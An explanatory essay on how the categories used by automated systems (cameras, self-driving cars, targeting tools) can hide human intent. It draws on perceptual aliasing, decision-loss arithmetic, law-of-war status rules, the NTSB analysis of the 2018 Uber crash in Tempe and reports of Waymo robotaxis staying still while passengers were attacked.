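# AI categories that hide human intent: threats, bystanders, combatants and civilians

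## How a category can hide what a person intends

Many automated systems that deal with people work in two steps. Software sorts what a sensor has recorded into a category, such as "person", "vehicle" or "gun", and a rule then sets the response for that category. Self-driving cars, school cameras, military targeting tools and the filters that control which questions a chatbot will answer work more or less like this. Because the response depends only on the category, two people in the same category get the same response even if they intend different things.

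Suppose a security camera watches the back gate of a warehouse. At eleven one night, a man in a dark jacket walks up to the gate with bolt cutters. He is a locksmith, and the tenant called him an hour ago because she lost her key. The next night, another man in a dark jacket walks up with bolt cutters to steal copper cable. The camera's software correctly labels both men "person", so an alarm that relies only on that label cannot ring for the thief and stay silent for the locksmith.

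A *category* is a group of situations that a system treats as the same kind of thing. The *label set* is the full list of categories that the system can output or was trained on; at the gate it might be "person", "vehicle", "animal" and "nothing". A *representation* is the set of internal numbers into which a trained model turns an image, a text or a record before it assigns a label. *Intent* is what a person is trying to bring about, as opposed to what the person looks like, holds or is doing at the moment. Both men at the gate hold bolt cutters and mean to cut a lock, but for different purposes.

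If the software labels the thief "animal", that is a *misclassification*, meaning it chose the wrong label from a set that contains the right one. More training images or a sharper lens will usually make such errors rarer. If it labels him "person", the label is correct, but the alarm is no more useful than before. The problem is then a *missing distinction*, a difference that ought to change the action but that the categories do not record. Raising the software's accuracy from 95% to 100% would only make it label both the locksmith and the thief "person" more reliably. Ordinary testing will not expose the problem, because testers score the model against the same label set and count "person" as correct for both men.

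### Perceptual aliasing

Researchers who train agents by reward (reinforcement learning) have worked on a general version of this problem, called *perceptual aliasing*, since the early 1990s. It occurs when two situations that call for different actions look the same to the agent. *Lateralization in Agents' Decision Making* (2023) illustrates it with a grid maze in which two squares give the agent the same input, although the shortest path to the goal starts with a different step from each. A rule that assigns a single step to that input will be wrong on one of the two squares, however long the agent trains.

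Even a partial overlap can hide intent. *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) separates exact aliasing, where two different scenes can produce an identical noise-free observation, from probabilistic aliasing, where the observation is almost as likely under one scene as the other. Cases involving people are probably mostly probabilistic. The thief may glance over his shoulder a little more often than the locksmith does, but not enough for anyone to want to call the police over a glance.

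*Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early remedies. Whitehead and Ballard's Lion algorithm (1991) identified the ambiguous states and steered the agent away from them. In 1992, Chrisman had the agent build a short-term memory, so that it could use earlier observations to distinguish two states that look the same now. At the warehouse, this memory would be a record of the tenant's phone call.

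Better models still have this problem. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) studies models that predict how a computer's graphical interface will respond to an action. It tests them on pairs of runs of real software that have the same visible screen and the same action, but different hidden states and different outcomes. A model whose only input is the screen has to make the same prediction for both runs, so it cannot be right about both. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) gradually increased the aliasing in a maze, meaning that more of its states looked alike, and every method got worse. At the highest setting, the best method succeeded 66% of the time, against 55% and 38% for two rivals. Its lead over the strongest rival barely changed, from 11.6 points with no added aliasing to 11.0 with the most, so it seems to be a better method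 in general rather than a specific solution to aliasing.

Later processing cannot fully solve this problem, for a mathematical reason. Let y be the fact that matters (locksmith or thief), x the recording, and z whatever the software computes from the recording. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The *data processing inequality* states that I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y), which means that no computation on the recording can yield more information about the man's purpose than the recording already held. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that with two classes, the best possible classifier working from z errs at least as often as the best possible classifier working from x. If z is the word "person" on both nights, it carries no information about y, and the best anyone can do with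 it is guess the more common kind of visitor.

The inequality applies to the best possible classifier, whereas real classifiers learn from limited data. Turgeman and Tirer prove, for a simplified model with two bell-shaped classes, that for any finite number of training examples some preprocessing step improves accuracy by removing variation unrelated to the class. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the related point that an encrypted message and its plain text hold the same information for a reader with unlimited computing power, yet decrypting the message helps a human reader. Processing can therefore make a difference in the data easier to detect, but it cannot recover one that an earlier step removed.

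The inequality also assumes what *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) calls "the absence of additional information sources". An intercom, a work order or a call to the tenant is outside the chain from recording to label, and any of them could show whether the person is the locksmith or the thief. Fixing the problem therefore requires adding such a source or preventing an earlier step from discarding the information that distinguishes the two.

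### What a missing distinction costs

How much the gap between category and intent matters depends on how harmful each mistake is and on the *base rate*, which is how common something is before considering evidence about the particular case. Suppose 1,000 situations share one category, and the person is a bystander in 990 of them and an attacker in 10. Acting against a bystander, for example by raising a false alarm or by locking a door and spoiling their evening, does 1 unit of harm. Failing to stop an attacker does 50 units, and handling anyone correctly does none.

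With one category, the system has one policy for all 1,000 people. If it always acts, it wrongs 990 bystanders, for a loss of 990. If it never acts, it lets ten attackers through, for a loss of 10 × 50 = 500. Choosing at random can't bring the loss below 500. If the system acts with probability q, the expected loss is 990q + 500(1 − q) = 500 + 490q, which is smallest when q is zero. A system that could tell the two groups apart would have a loss of 0, but applying the shared label more reliably can't reduce the loss below 500. Never acting is also the right choice in 990 cases out of 1,000, so a system that stops no attackers could truthfully be described as 99% accurate.

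*Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (Huang, 2026) gives the general form of this sum and credits the mathematics to much older work in statistics. An "aliasing cell" is a set of situations that the representation merges. The extra loss from merging a cell is the loss from the best single action for the whole cell, minus the loss from choosing the best action for each situation separately. The total is the sum of these differences over all cells. The example has only one cell, so its total is 500 − 0. Randomising never beats the best single action, because the loss from a mixture of actions is an average of their individual losses, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

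Under Huang's formula, merging situations into one category does no harm exactly when a single action is best for every situation in that category that can actually occur. A fire sprinkler doesn't need to distinguish arson from accident, because water is the right response to both. Leaving intent out of a label set is a fault only when intent should change the response.

A small change in the base rate can reverse the best policy for a system that can't distinguish attackers from bystanders. If the 1,000 include 20 attackers instead of 10, never acting has a loss of 1,000 and always acting has a loss of 980. The lower-loss blanket policy therefore changes from ignoring everyone to acting against everyone, even though nothing about any individual bystander has changed.

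Even a poor signal can help a lot. Suppose a second sensor flags 8 of the original 10 attackers and, wrongly, 99 of the 990 bystanders. Acting only on the flags gives a total harm of 199, with 99 from the wronged bystanders and 100 from the two missed attackers. That is well under the 500 from never acting, but the reduction comes partly at the expense of 99 people who bear no harm under that policy. The calculation also depends on counting a wronged bystander as 1, which is reasonable for an alarm but not for a weapon. If acting means shooting, and a dead bystander also counts as 50, the total harm from always acting is 49,500.

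### Where the distinction gets lost

A system can lose a difference between two people at the sensor, in the label set, in the learned representation, or in the rule that turns a label into an action. A loss at any of these stages keeps the difference from affecting what the system does, and each stage needs a different repair.

Later stages of a system cannot recover information that the sensor did not capture. A camera without a microphone does not record a locksmith saying "I'm at your gate" into his phone, and a single still frame does not show movement. The system can get this information only from a different sensor or another source.

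When the people who write a label set leave out a distinction, a model trained on those labels may still learn it. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into five pairs and trained a network on those five labels. They then grouped the network's representations by similarity, without using any labels, and recovered the original ten classes. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to add a missing category later, but the original CIFAR-10 classes look different from one another, and a locksmith and a thief may not.

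Training can also make examples within a class harder to tell apart. In *neural collapse*, which occurs in the last phase of training a classifier, the representations of all the examples in a class move towards the class average. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says this suppresses all other information about the class. Yang and colleagues dispute that all of it is lost, because they could recover the ten classes from the small variation that remained. Both can be right in practice, because a difference within a class may remain but be too faint for the next stage to use.

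A model's representation of images hardly captures some of the differences between them. *un²CLIP* (2025) evaluates versions of CLIP, a model that links images to captions, on pairs of pictures that CLIP represents as near neighbours but another vision model places far apart. The pairs cover nine kinds of detail, including which way something faces, what state it is in and where things are relative to each other. A guard watching the gate would use much the same details to guess what a visitor intended.

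CLIP is bad at matching captions to images when the caption depends on which object has which colour, even though its image representations contain that information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple classifiers directly on the image representations to detect an object that stood out only by its combination of colour and shape. The classifiers scored above 80% in scenes with as many as 35 objects. The information was lost when CLIP compared the image with the caption, so retraining the image side would have targeted the wrong stage.

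The action rule is the last place where a category can hide intent. If the software labels guards and visitors separately but the rule sounds the alarm for either, the distinction has no effect. A rule can also attach assumptions to a label. The software in the automated Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 inferred an object's likely goal from its label. The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli military system that marked people in Gaza as suspected operatives, is partly about how much that one label covered.

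### Why intent matters, and where it does not settle the matter

Ordinary morality and criminal law depend heavily on intent. A woman who pushes a man off a ladder to hurt him has attacked him, but she hasn't if she trips and knocks the ladder over, even if his injury is the same. A shopkeeper who punches a robber to stop the next blow is defending himself, though a photograph of the punch could look like an assault. Legal systems generally punish a planned killing more severely than a careless one, and they allow proportionate force against an unlawful attack.

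But other things matter besides intent. A driver who falls asleep and drifts towards a bus queue means no harm, but anyone able to stop the car should do so. A man who wishes his neighbour dead and does nothing about it has committed no crime. Someone may sincerely believe he is defending himself and still use far more force than the danger called for. Danger may matter more than intent for a system whose only job is to prevent a collision. Intent matters more when the system can accuse, punish or hurt someone.

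The law of war depends even less on private intention and ties protection mainly to status and conduct. Its main treaty text is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), which states adopted in 1977. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, publishes the text. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants.

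A *combatant*, under Article 43, is a member of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, other than medical personnel and chaplains, and has the right to take a direct part in the fighting. Because the definition depends on membership, a conscript who hates the war and intends to fire over everyone's head is still a combatant, and the enemy may lawfully attack him. A *civilian*, under Article 50, is roughly anyone who does not belong to such forces, except people who spontaneously take up arms against an invader and carry them openly. Under Article 51, civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". According to the ICRC's online casebook, a state may punish a civilian, but not a combatant, merely for having fought.

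*Hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", describes a person who has lost or given up the ability to fight and whom nobody may attack. Article 41 covers anyone in the enemy's power, anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and anyone unable to defend himself because of wounds or sickness. In every case, the person must not commit hostile acts or try to escape. An intention to surrender protects a person only once he expresses it, so a soldier who has privately decided to give up but keeps walking forward with his rifle is not yet protected.

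A civilian loses protection from attack during *direct participation in hostilities*, a phrase the treaties use without defining. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) gives the ICRC's reading, which followed five meetings of legal experts. Under this reading, an act must pass three tests. It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, either alone or as an integral part of a specific operation. It must also be designed to help one side by harming the other (*belligerent nexus*). A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part, but one who drives the same ammunition from the factory to a port is not, although the truck remains a lawful target.

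Melzer distinguishes belligerent nexus from intent. The nexus depends on the objective purpose of the act, not the state of mind of the person doing it. Civilians whom an armed group has forced to fight can therefore lose protection, and so can children. State of mind matters only in extreme cases, such as when a driver does not know that his vehicle carries a remote-controlled bomb and so keeps his protection. The experts agreed almost unanimously that motives cannot guide a split-second decision to fire, because nobody can reliably establish a civilian's motives during an operation.

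An observer has to work out a person's purpose from the circumstances, which a label such as "crowd on road" or "armed man" leaves out. Melzer describes a crowd blocking a road and holding up an army. Refugees in flight are not taking a direct part in hostilities, but the analysis changes if the crowd is blocking the road so that insurgents can get away. Similarly, a civilian who uses necessary force to stop marauding soldiers from committing murder or rape keeps his protection, even if he seriously harms them.

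The correct category for one person can also change within an afternoon, because an individual civilian regains protection each time a hostile act ends. But members of a non-state armed group whose continuous function is combat lose protection for as long as they hold that role, even between operations. The ICRC's guidance does not bind states, and some military lawyers reject parts of it. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, argues that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity and so makes its list of hostile acts too narrow. Whoever writes a label set for a targeting system would have to take a side in that argument, perhaps without noticing.

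Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person of uncertain status as a civilian, and Melzer applies the same presumption when it is unclear whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities. This resembles the policy of never acting in the cost example, except that the law applies regardless of how the costs compare. If software must output either "combatant" or "civilian" and cannot report doubt, its output doesn't show the commander when the presumption applies.

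A correct label can also rest on irrelevant evidence. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of a soldier who concludes that a man is a civilian because he has seen the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières helping him. The man is a civilian, but the charity also helps fighters. Devitt borrows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which someone knows that a person is a civilian only if they would have believed otherwise had the person not been one, so a label that would be the same in either case fails.

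Devitt also retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, about a young Afghan girl who herded goats in a circle around his sniper team while reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. Devitt calls her a combatant. On Melzer's reading, she was more likely a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, since that includes passing tactical intelligence to an attacking force, and a child can do so too. Scharre's team did not target her. An autonomous weapon might lawfully have done so, because the category that fits her does not take age into account.

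## The Tempe crash: an automated car that inferred goals from object labels

At 9:58 pm on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90, and experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had been driving it for about 19 minutes. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but for most of the last six seconds before the crash she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

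The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the software's records of the drive. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software tracked her until the car hit her but never labelled her a pedestrian, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

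In this case, which involved no attack, the intention that mattered was the pedestrian's intention to cross the road. The software tried to infer it from the label it had given her.

### From label to predicted path

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes how the software turned sensor readings into predictions. A laser scanner (lidar), radars and cameras detected an object, and the software estimated its speed and direction. The software then labelled the object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown). It used the label and the object's location to assign a goal. For example, it gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to generate several possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's path, the car changed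 speed or direction.

Guessing a goal from a label is usually reasonable, because most bicycles in a traffic lane are travelling along it. But three design choices made the method fragile.

- Objects labelled "other" got no goal. The software treated them as standing still, and it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.
- Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either. The software could still predict that one would cross, based on her observed movement, but only if it kept detecting her as a pedestrian.
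- Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history and predicted its path as if it had just appeared.

All three affected the last few seconds before the crash, which the NTSB reconstructed from the car's data. The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
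| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
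| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency detected, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; warning sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

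The software restarted its tracking each time it relabelled Herzberg. At a brisk walking pace of 5 feet a second, she would have covered about 28 feet in 5.6 seconds, enough to show clearly that she was crossing the road. In the 0.3 seconds after the software relabelled her a vehicle, she would have moved about 18 inches, and the software predicted that she would travel along the lane.

The prediction 1.5 seconds before impact was probably the most dangerous. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, but the software had just relabelled her "other" and therefore treated her as standing still. It planned to pass her on the right, the space she was walking into, and that plan no longer worked 0.3 seconds later.

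### How much each fault mattered

The first fault was a misclassification, since the label set already contained "pedestrian". The second was that the goals the software could then assign to a person did not explicitly include crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so it could not predict that she would do this until it detected her doing it.

Adding this goal for pedestrians would probably not have saved Herzberg on its own, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. A steady "pedestrian" label might have been enough without the new goal, since the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement. The NTSB says at one point that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. That explanation of the wrong label seems incomplete, because the crosswalk rule concerned goals,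 which the software assigned after labelling. The Board's later analysis is clearer and treats the wrong label, the lost history and the missing goal as separate reasons.

The loss of the object's movement history looks at first like the bigger software fault. A bicycle travelling along a lane and one being pushed across it can look alike for an instant, a problem called perceptual aliasing, and a system needs memory to tell them apart. The car's sensors had captured several seconds of sideways movement, but the software discarded that record each time it relabelled the object. Bayesian methods for inferring goals also need this kind of record, because they work back from a person's movements to the aims that would explain them.

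But keeping the history might not have been enough. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had up to 1.1 seconds of unbroken tracking, during which Herzberg would have moved 5 or 6 feet sideways. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The lane-following goal seems to have outweighed the evidence of her movement, although the Board warns that path prediction depended on many factors beyond those it lists. Assigning bicycles a goal of crossing, or giving the assigned goal less weight, might have helped at that point.

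The omission was also foreseeable. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and they told investigators that they routinely met them while testing. The central reservation next to the crash site had a decorative brick layout that looked like a path, though signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet away. When the city later counted traffic on that stretch, it found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in a day, compared with an average of 16,800 northbound vehicles. A musical event nearby probably raised the number of pedestrians. It was therefore reasonable to guess that a typical object there was a vehicle travelling along its lane, but unsafe to rely on that guess when the exception could be a person on foot.

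### The brakes and the operator

Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the car could brake hard in an emergency, because its experimental software might raise false alarms and make the car swerve or brake hard unnecessarily. During this "action suppression", the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If braking within the allowed limit could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

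Without the one-second delay, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but with less force. Based on the recorded speeds, it was roughly 73 feet from her when the delay began. Braking immediately at Uber's limit of 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 30 mph. The Board accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre could be reasonable in experimental software, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk.

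The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise one set of commands over another. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its system, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed track with a crash dummy pushing a bicycle. In the simulation, the Volvo system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, once it had detected a person on a collision course, so it did not have to predict a crossing several seconds ahead.

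The operator could also have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was about 243 feet away and had just entered the lane to the car's left. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Street lights lit her path, and nothing blocked the view. But the operator looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before it. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down in the same direction, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

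An attentive operator, Volvo's braking system or better path prediction might each have prevented the death, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100. The car detected the pedestrian early enough to respond, but failed to do so because of the labels and goals its software assigned to her. That failure was fatal because other safeguards were missing.

The Board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient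 oversight of testing.

The Board didn't name the wrong labels or the missing goal in that statement, although it did find that Uber had failed to manage the risk they posed. It reasoned that experimental software will fail, so safety depends on the safeguards behind it. This is persuasive as far as it goes, but an inattentive operator was almost as predictable as a jaywalker. The Board also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and that Uber had made this harder by going from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

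The NTSB does not assign legal liability. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed two of the three rules. The software could now assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

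Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the new version correctly labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That would have prevented the crash. We can't tell from this test which change mattered most, because the new software included all of them, along with others, and also labelled her correctly. Rerunning the data with one change at a time would have been much more informative.

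### Predicting who will cross

Researchers now usually treat crossing intention as a separate prediction problem. They train a model on video of people near roads to predict whether a particular person is about to cross, rather than giving every pedestrian a standard goal.

The model in *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) uses about half a second of video (16 frames) to predict whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. One part uses the pedestrian's past positions and the car's speed to forecast the pedestrian's positions and the car's speed over the next two seconds. Another processes the video images with the pedestrian's past and predicted positions drawn on them. The third measures where the pedestrian is relative to the road, pavement, and nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The model combines all three into a yes-or-no prediction.

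They tested it on two standard collections of driving video. On PIE, filmed in clear weather in Toronto, the model was right 93% of the time. It identified 88% of the people who crossed (its recall), and 86% of its predictions that someone would cross were correct (its precision). On JAAD, filmed in North America and Europe in more varied weather, accuracy was 89%, recall 82% and precision 65%. That accuracy is only about 9 percentage points higher than always answering "will not cross" would score on JAAD.

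Recall fell to 74% on PIE and 62% on JAAD when Landry and Akhloufi trained a single model on both collections and left out the car's speed, which JAAD does not record as a number. The model therefore missed more than a third of the people who crossed in JAAD. Landry and Akhloufi attribute part of the drop to the missing speed, but suspect that models also learn the peculiarities of one collection. A car has to use one model in many places, so these lower figures are probably the better guide to performance on the road.

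In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) took five earlier models and shuffled one input at a time among similar traffic scenes to see how much worse the predictions became. The pedestrian's position in the image and the car's speed mattered most, and the researchers warned that speed could bias the predictions. One likely reason is that human drivers tend to slow down when they see someone about to cross. The car's speed may then reflect the driver's judgment, which isn't available to software that has to make that judgment itself. Before the Tempe crash, the car held a steady 44 or 45 mph until it began slowing for its turn.

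Predicting who will cross is harder in conditions more like those in Tempe. For *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025), Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues collected video of more than 5,000 pedestrians in dense South Asian traffic, including jaywalkers, night scenes and streets without crosswalks. They tested eight models, all older than TrajFusionNet+, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random person who crosses as more likely to cross than a random person who doesn't. The best model scored 0.71, compared with 0.86 on PIE and 0.5 for guessing.

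Darkness lowered the models' scores more than the lack of signals did. The best model's score fell from 0.74 by day to 0.65 at night, and another's fell from 0.65 to 0.51, barely better than guessing. The best model did slightly better in places without signals (0.72) than in places with them (0.66). Bokkasam and colleagues also describe pedestrians who hesitate, stop or turn back after starting to cross, so even a correct reading of someone's intention can be out of date a second later.

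Predicting that someone will cross also differs from knowing what she intends. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines crossing intention as a person's internal decision, and crossing prediction as a forecast that she will be in the road. A woman may decide to cross but wait for a lorry to pass first. The paper's model uses cues such as gaze, head direction and hesitation, together with distance and traffic. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, was 0.90 on a collection of 110 videos and 0.78 on a larger, more varied one of 204. But the gaze and hesitation cues came from people's written descriptions of the videos, so a car would first have to extract them from its own cameras. The intentions the model learned to predict were also annotators' judgements, which nobody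 can check against what the pedestrians had in mind.

These models make predictions only for pedestrians that other software has already detected. Landry and Akhloufi's model, for example, relies on earlier stages for detection and tracking. Such a model would never have run on Herzberg, because Uber's software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" until the car hit her. Even with the right label, it would predict only whether she was likely to cross. It would make the same prediction for someone stepping into the road to attack a robotaxi as for someone walking home.

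## Robotaxis that stop for attackers as they do for pedestrians

A driverless taxi that stops for anyone standing in front of it protects pedestrians, but it also lets anyone trap its passengers. Riders in San Francisco have reported several such incidents with cars from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Unlike the Uber car in the Tempe crash, these cars stopped for the people around them, then stayed put while those people threatened the passengers. This error is the opposite of a false alarm, because the car treats a threat as a bystander.

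### Three incidents in San Francisco

In September 2024, a man stood in front of a Waymo car that was waiting at a red light on Mission Street. He left and came back with a second man, and the two demanded the passenger's phone number. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, identified her as Amina V. The car stayed still for the few minutes this lasted, and its screen said help was coming. It didn't start again after the men had moved, so she pressed the support button. The car set off while she was talking to an agent, but it is unclear whether the agent made it move. The agent offered to call the police, but she declined because the men had gone. According to The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted*, the agent told her that support staff had seen what was happening through the car's cameras.

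Doug Fulop's ride in January 2026 was more frightening. A man crossed in front of the car, turned back and began screaming. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and open its locked doors, and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them that it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. The software did not let them take the wheel. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off. The police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supported Fulop's account.

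On 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo robotaxi carrying Sherman Watson at Pierce and Lombard streets. *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Remained Immobilized While Vandals Smashed Vehicle with Passenger Inside* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reports that the car stayed still after one of the men grabbed its bumper. Remote support declined Watson's request to move it while the men climbed on it and smashed its windows. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the attack lasted about ten minutes, that Watson had no way to sound the horn, and that the windscreen shattered while he was in the front passenger seat. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. Both summaries rely on one San Francisco Chronicle story, and neither reports how the attack ended.

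### Where hostility stopped making a difference

These incidents show that the cars' response did not depend on whether the people nearby were hostile, but Waymo's perception software may still have registered the hostility. Software that recognised every punch but followed a rule against moving with a person close by would have behaved the same way. Waymo's records could settle the question by showing whether the software represented Fulop's attacker differently from a harmless pedestrian.

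Fulop's party told Waymo about the attack while it was happening, and Watson asked support to move his car. In both cases, support staff who had heard about the threat left the car where it was, so a better hostility detector would probably not have freed either passenger. Whatever the software recorded, the rule for moving the car did not distinguish attackers from pedestrians. As of May 2024, Waymo advised passengers who felt threatened to call 911 and warned them that the car might stay still until the police arrived, which is consistent with such a rule.

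It is less clear what the staff could have done to help. In a February 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Waymo said that its remote assistants do not drive the cars. They answer requests from the driving software and can suggest a path around an obstacle, but the software remains in control and is supposed to reject an unsafe path. The support agents who talk to passengers can change a destination or tell the car to pull over, as The Washington Post reported, but they cannot choose its route. Fulop says that Waymo would not move the car with someone nearby, but it may also have been unable to.

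### The case for yielding to everyone

It makes sense to build a car that yields to everyone, because one that drove off whenever its software judged someone hostile would sometimes drive at an innocent person. A man hammering on the window may want to warn the passengers about a child behind the car, and someone sprawled across the bonnet may be ill. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Washington Post that passengers cannot make the car break the rules of the road, for example by driving at a person in self-defence.

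An example with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that people block occupied robotaxis 10,000 times in a year, and that 100 of these encounters are attacks. A hostility detector flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the 9,900 innocent encounters. Whenever the detector flags someone, the car drives forward and its passengers escape unhurt, but one time in ten the car seriously injures the person in front. If the car waits during an attack, the attacker seriously injures a passenger one time in fifty.

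| Policy | Passengers seriously injured | Innocent people seriously injured | Attackers seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive at anyone flagged | 0.2 | 9.9 | 9 |

The detector flags 90 attackers and 99 innocent people, so the car would drive at innocent people more often than at attackers. Even excluding injuries to attackers, driving forward causes about ten serious injuries a year, compared with two from waiting. Driving forward would cause fewer injuries than waiting only if the detector flagged fewer than one innocent person in 550 while still flagging 90% of the attackers.

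If injuries to attackers are again ignored, this result depends on attacks being rare. With innocent encounters still at 9,900, driving forward would be better once there were more than 550 attacks a year. If attackers' injuries count the same as anyone else's, waiting is better however many attacks there are, because under these assumptions the car is more dangerous to an attacker than he is to the passengers. A detector used where attackers more often had knives or guns would need different figures.

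The example also treats the number of attacks as fixed, but a car that always yields may well attract more of them. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) relays press reports of a man who boxed the cars in with traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Waymo counted at least 30 such episodes by November 2026, and Denver prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges. The table also leaves out fear, the main harm to passengers in all three San Francisco incidents.

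### Waymo's reply and the riders' reactions

Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokeswoman, called the attack on Fulop's car very unfortunate but a "rare occurrence", and said that the support team had stayed on the phone throughout. In 2024, the company had described such situations as "exceedingly rare" and said it provided about 100,000 rides a week. By February 2026, it was providing more than 400,000. Attacks could be as rare as Waymo says and still be a problem worth fixing. If one ride in a million involved an attack like Fulop's, there would be about 21 a year.

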